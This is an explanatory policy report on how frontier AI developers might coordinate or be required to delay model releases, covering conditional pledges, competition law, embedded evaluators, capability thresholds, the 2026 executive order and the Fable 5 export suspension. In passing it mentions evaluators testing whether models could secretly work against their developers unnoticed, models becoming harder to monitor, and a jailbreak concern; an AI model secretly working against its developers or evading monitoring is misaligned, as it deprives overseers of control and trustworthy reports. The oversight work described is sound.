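Suppose each company can sign a pledge to wait that takes effect only if all three sign. If any company refuses, nobody is bound and they each get 3, as before. If all three sign and keep their word, they each get 6. Refusing gains a company nothing, and signing can't leave it worse off because it never has to wait alone.

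The trouble starts after they have signed. A company that secretly prepares to release early gets 8 if the others keep waiting. Suppose there is a probability *d* that the others discover this in time to hurry too, in which case everyone gets 3. The cheat can then expect

3*d* + 8(1 − *d*) = 8 − 5*d*

A company that keeps its promise gets 6, so cheating would leave it worse off only if the companies have a better than 40% chance of catching a cheat in time (*d* > 0.4).

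False alarms weaken the pledge, so an accurate inspector is more useful than one who accuses too readily. If there is a 20% chance that someone wrongly accuses an honest company and the agreement collapses, waiting is worth 5.4 instead of 6. The chance of catching a real cheat then has to exceed 52% for waiting to be the better choice.

The companies also have to decide how many of them must sign for the agreement to take effect. Requiring all of them gives each one a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has this problem, since it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it and several never have. Requiring only two of the three companies would remove the veto, but the company that stayed out would get 8 while the two that waited got 3 each, so every company would want to be the one that stayed out.

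In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made something similar to a conditional commitment, promising that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Under Anthropic's current policy, whether it pauses depends on how far ahead it is, so a rival can't trigger a pause by promising to wait too. No leading developer appears to have published a pledge like the one in the example.

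### When does competition law forbid an agreement to wait?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between rivals more than decisions a company makes alone. A company can normally postpone its own model without asking anyone. If three companies agree to postpone theirs, customers lose the chance to buy from whichever would have released first, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

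A safety motive doesn't automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. Their alleged aim was very different from that of a safety pause, but the case shows that an agreement about when to introduce a technology can lead to a lawsuit.

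Rivals face less antitrust risk when they share safety research or develop common tests that each can choose whether to use. They face more when they agree on release dates or exchange confidential plans. Conditional pledges are among the riskier arrangements, because a court could treat several matching pledges as one agreement even if each company announced its own separately. American companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they begin, and governments can pass an exemption or require the wait themselves.

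Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Days later, according to the Free Press Journal, Sam Altman said companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence that they would act responsibly. His examples were independent auditors and safety cases, which are written arguments that a planned step is safe enough. OpenAI now prepares safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves through trial and error.

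The two statements are compatible. A company can hire an auditor or write a safety case without an agreement with its rivals, so Altman is right that it needn't wait for an exemption. But his argument doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully agree on how long to hold back their next models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When a rival releases a model, other companies can't tell when it finished training the model or which tests it skipped. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

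The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. By the end of November, the two companies had reached quite different arrangements.

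| | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Materials and staff relevant to each project |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short projects, no access to internal Slack messages, limits on whom evaluators can talk to |
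| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Varies; Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published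 an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

OpenAI's projects are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes them. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

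Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, mainly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given the public promise. The three have a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main complaint. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase.

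Redactions can limit even a generous arrangement. Anthropic, for example, removed key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that METR's assessment was separate from the promise of embedded evaluators. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make the assessment harder to check, but argues that the details could have shown other developers how to go faster.

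His argument is reasonable for a report on what makes research faster, but much weaker for checking a promise to wait. An evaluator could confirm when a company finished a model and when it first used it without revealing how the model works. To support a conditional pledge, evaluators would need the right to publish those dates promptly and to see the training and usage records behind them. Neither company has announced an arrangement specifically for this.

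There may also be too few evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it had struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could help it compare their practices, but a mistake or loss of independence at one small organisation would then affect checks on two leading developers.

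### A shared threshold for slowing down

Developers could instead agree on a level of capability beyond which everyone needs stronger safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for such standards. The first would limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI, which can't see how careful its rivals are, argued that shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind.

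OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *N* is the number of tokens, and *B* is the sum of −log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

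perplexity = 2^(*B*/*N*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity is a practical shared measure because a developer can calculate it with little compute during training, before a model has learned to use tools or answer questions. It also continues to improve after models reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI published its progress on perplexity over time, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive.

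Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with *B* equal to 500. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7. The companies could solve this by dividing *B* by the number of characters, which gives 0.5 for both models. They would also need a test text that none of them had trained on, perhaps one that an outside organisation kept secret.

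A more serious problem is that perplexity may not measure what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The other tests matter because a developer could otherwise build a more dangerous model while staying below the threshold.

For the first threshold, OpenAI would require developers to show that they can monitor their models, because it has found more capable models harder to monitor. It doesn't give a perplexity score for this threshold or say how good the monitoring would have to be. Outsiders may have to judge such questions, and they won't always get a clear answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But even with extensive private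 data, it could say only that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The leader also loses more under a threshold than under a common waiting period. Suppose one company reaches the threshold in January and takes three months to develop the required safeguards. A rival reaches it in March, copies those safeguards from the leader's published research and is also ready in April. The leader has lost its whole lead and paid for the safety research that both companies use. It would have a reason to keep its safety methods secret unless the standard rewarded sharing them.

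### Can good practice spread through competition?

Amodei bases his case for a race to the top, in which rivals match one developer's good practice, largely on recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many came because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

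If he is right, a careful developer benefits before it releases its model, since good researchers may join it during the wait. But this works only for practices that candidates can see. A published promise to admit evaluators may impress them, but they may never hear that a developer decided to skip a week of testing.

On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz doubts that the reasons candidates give are reliable. People who want to work at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may cite its safety practices whether or not those practices drew them there. This could mislead other companies about what recruits want, though he still thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, and nobody seems to have measured how often rivals changed a practice because of what candidates told them.

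Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He doesn't think the better practice makes up for the race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei also accepts that a company can have some influence without leading. A developer could therefore give up some of its lead and still attract recruits with its good practice, though probably fewer.

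The evaluator promises are a useful test of the theory. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei published it, which suggests that a public example does influence rivals. But two months later, OpenAI's actual arrangement was much weaker than Anthropic's. A rival can easily copy an announcement, and then has less reason to copy the harder part.

### Which arrangements relieve the most pressure?

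The table ranks the arrangements by how much they could help a company with a finished frontier model. Such a company's largest losses from waiting are usually sales and its lead over competitors.

| Rank | Arrangement | Pressure it relieves | Use in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional commitments with outside verification | Losing customers and a lead to a rival that doesn't wait | Evaluators have begun work; no such pledge |
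| 2 | Default waiting period that rivals also adopt | The same, and having to justify a delay | Anthropic only, for internal use |
| 3 | Shared thresholds | Falling behind less careful rivals | Proposed |
| 4 | Race to the top | Getting nothing in return for caution | Yes, with uneven results |
| 5 | Pre-publication review | Having to defend a delay alone | Yes, at some companies and conferences |
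| 6 | Hashes and preserved dates | Losing credit for a discovery | Rarely, if at all |

Outside evaluators aren't ranked separately because they relieve little competitive pressure on their own. A company that lets them in still loses customers if it waits and its rivals don't. But evaluators make a conditional commitment believable. Without them, that commitment would probably rank below the default waiting period, which outsiders can check more easily.

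Hashes and pre-publication review would be the priority for an academic with no product to sell, and they are also much easier to introduce than a conditional pledge. A single conference could decide to recognise hashes before its next deadline. A conditional pledge would need several competing companies, their lawyers and an inspector they all accepted. It would also need a way to deal with developers who refuse to sign, including those that release open weights and could end the protection for everyone.

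## Can governments make waiting compulsory?

A government can restrain even companies that would refuse to sign a pledge. In June 2026 the American government held back new models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law on when developers may release a model.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump postponed an order on frontier models that he had planned to sign on 21 May, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June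 allows up to 30 days.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
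3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days run up to the day the trusted partners receive the model, although some news reports described them as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could satisfy the order by giving the government two days, and would break no rule by giving it none. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen wouldn't qualify on that ground.

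Officials finished the detailed framework by early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also refused to disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that it was still unpublished in September. The test itself may need to be secret, since publishing it could show attackers what to look for, but developers can't build a shared expectation around rules that most of them haven't read.

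### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just launched two versions of the same model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed sensitive requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, was for a small group of security experts and infrastructure providers.

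On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. The company disabled them for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this was necessary to comply, presumably because the company couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in a note republished on Mondaq as *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

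The government appears to have feared a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had a similar reason for holding back Mythos Preview in April.

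Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence". According to The Indian Express, the company said the technique was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws in a demonstration, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

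If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension prevented little harm from this technique. But a demonstration on easy flaws doesn't show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't publish the evidence outsiders would need to judge.

Transformer argues that the directive amounted to a licensing regime of the worst kind. It accepts that officials may need the power to stop a dangerous release, but says they acted after the launch, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, under laws meant for another purpose. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility had motivated the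 directive. A few days earlier, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that even the voluntary order could let officials act against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes him.

### GPT-5.6 and the return of access

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' details. The company called this a short-term step towards wider availability and said such government oversight should not become permanent. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral.

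OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government force a rival's models offline, so it had good reason to doubt that refusing would let it release GPT-5.6 to the public any sooner. Officials can enforce a voluntary arrangement more easily when they have a compulsory power in reserve, but companies then can't easily tell what is really voluntary.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on the same day. On 30 June, it dropped the licence requirement for both versions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The restrictions, which had lasted 18 days, showed that a government can stop access to a hosted model within hours. The directive would have been almost useless if Anthropic had published the weights.

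### What the law requires before a release

Most existing AI laws require developers to disclose information but don't require them to wait. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Under these laws, developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, which gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later.

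SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Publishing the report six weeks after launch, as xAI did for Grok 4, would now be unlawful for a model above the threshold. But the law doesn't require developers to wait between the report and the launch, so a developer can publish an alarming report and launch the model on the same day.

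SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' promises, because large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it early could break the law, though the company can avoid this by promising less. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also doubts that officials could write reporting rules that would be hard for a reluctant developer to game.

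New York came closer to regulating releases directly. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that made it much more like California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

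The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before launching a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

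The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary addition to these laws. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could therefore improve checks inside the companies without delaying any model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing away from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

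| Measure | Must the developer publish? | Must it test or admit auditors? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | It must report its risk assessments; no compulsory outside audit | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly; much of the information goes only to regulators | Yes, it must test | Yes, usually after launch |
| June executive order | No | No, access is voluntary | No |
| Export-control directive | No | No | Yes, for foreign nationals |
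| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |

None of these measures sets a minimum time between finishing a model and releasing it.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the government should be able to block models that failed. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, evaluators would also be rated and assigned to companies, so that a developer couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

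In November he extended the argument from releases to what companies do internally. The essay sets out five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.
- **Compulsory testing and audits** by government agencies or licensed outsiders.
- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier company.
- **A waiting period** before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
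- **Capability thresholds** that a company may not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would start at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would limit AI research without itself delaying a public release. Under a 60-day period, a company that finished a model on 1 March could sell access that day if the model had passed its tests, but couldn't use it to improve future frontier models until 30 April. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt.

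As Lifland quotes it, the proposal forbids using the model to enhance future frontier models and does not limit the ban to the company that made it. This would be hard to enforce if the model were already on sale, because a rival could buy access and use it in its own research. An evaluator inside the first company wouldn't see this, so officials would need usage records from both companies. Postponing the release as well would be easier to check, but it would deprive everyone else of the model.

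The rule would also apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He considers both figures highly uncertain.

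The final principle would affect releases more directly, because officials could block training, internal use or a release if a model crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds and would have an agency set them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules.

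### Bills in Congress

Congress has several narrower proposals before it, and some would give officials a power to stop a model:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would require outside audits and incident reports from developers that train models above 10^26 calculations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now proposes to let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that her new version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models.
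- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident.
- **A Senate draft** that Reuters described in September would create a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- **A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders** would ban superintelligent AI altogether. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

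The definitions in the Kill Switch Act leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach of Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. To be covered, a system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have earned nothing, and a free open-weight model might never earn that much.

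Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January. Their leaders want to act on AI, but Stanton expects a cool response from the White House (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. A compulsory wait would therefore need Republican support. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills have had some, at least from their co-sponsors.

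### How a common rule changes the cost of waiting

In the two-company game, any charge above 2 for hurrying made both companies wait. A law that imposes a large enough charge can do the same without either company having to trust the other, and companies that obey it aren't making an agreement that competition law might forbid.

Anthropic's expected revenue for the quarter ending in June 2026 was about $120 million a day. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 12 minutes of that revenue. The Kill Switch Act's highest penalty, $20 million for each day a company defies an emergency order, equals about a sixth of a day's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for any company too large for the €15 million maximum to apply. A company would compare these fines with the gain from releasing one model early, which is less than its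 whole revenue, but a large developer might still find the American penalties affordable. The effectiveness of a power to stop the release depends less on the size of the fine, as long as the company obeys.

How the government organises the wait also affects who loses by it. In Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks calls the plan for compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. His point about queues is reasonable. Suppose an agency can test one model at a time and each test takes 30 days. If three companies submit models in the same week, they can release them after 30, 60 and 90 days. The last company waits two months longer than the first, although both obeyed the same rule. A fixed waiting period avoids this because every company's period runs at the same time,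 but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the model by the end. Combining a fixed period with compulsory testing would require enough testers to finish within the period.

### Small companies and official discretion

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's plan partly answers this by covering only frontier companies, so a video start-up would probably have no obligations under it. The objection is stronger for a company trying to become the next frontier developer, which would have to pay for audits and delay its first major model before it had much income. A threshold based on revenue as well as computing power would help, though a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

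Le Pogam also says that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair, because Amodei calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. But a procedure can't settle what counts as an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports the power to block models, but expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same weakness in a proposal by OpenAI, which gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or create the bodies to assess models.

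The Fable 5 suspension shows why these details matter. A law could require officials to state which test a model had failed, give the developer their evidence and set a date for reconsidering the decision. It could also let the developer appeal to a court. Some evidence about hacking would have to stay secret, but a judge or cleared evaluator could examine it. These safeguards would take time, so officials would also need an emergency power that expired after a short period unless they justified extending it.

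### Developers outside the country

An American law can bind American companies and restrict what foreign ones sell in the United States, but it can't stop a company in China from publishing weights. Leading open-weight models follow closed ones by several months, so during a long American wait, a developer not bound by the law could release a model with much the same capability. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that place models on the European market, but the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

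Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. Amodei's November essay estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, Lifland's estimated delay of three and a half to five months could use up from under a third of a 12-month lead to over four fifths of a six-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

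Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead over China while American companies use some of that lead for safety. He would block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from renting computing power abroad, and make it harder to train models on the output of American ones. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Such controls might give American companies more time, but they can't restrain a developer that already has enough chips. They could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

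The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak, mainly because it disagrees with him about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small without stopping development. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. A domestic rule could be enough if Amodei is right about the time needed, but if Lifland is right, even a strict one would only postpone the problem.

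After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel, which Amodei praised, could help each government respond after an incident, but a joint waiting period would require each to know when the other's companies had finished a model and begun to use it. METR can learn this at Anthropic because the company let METR's staff in. Neither government has announced that it would admit the other's inspectors to its country's AI laboratories.
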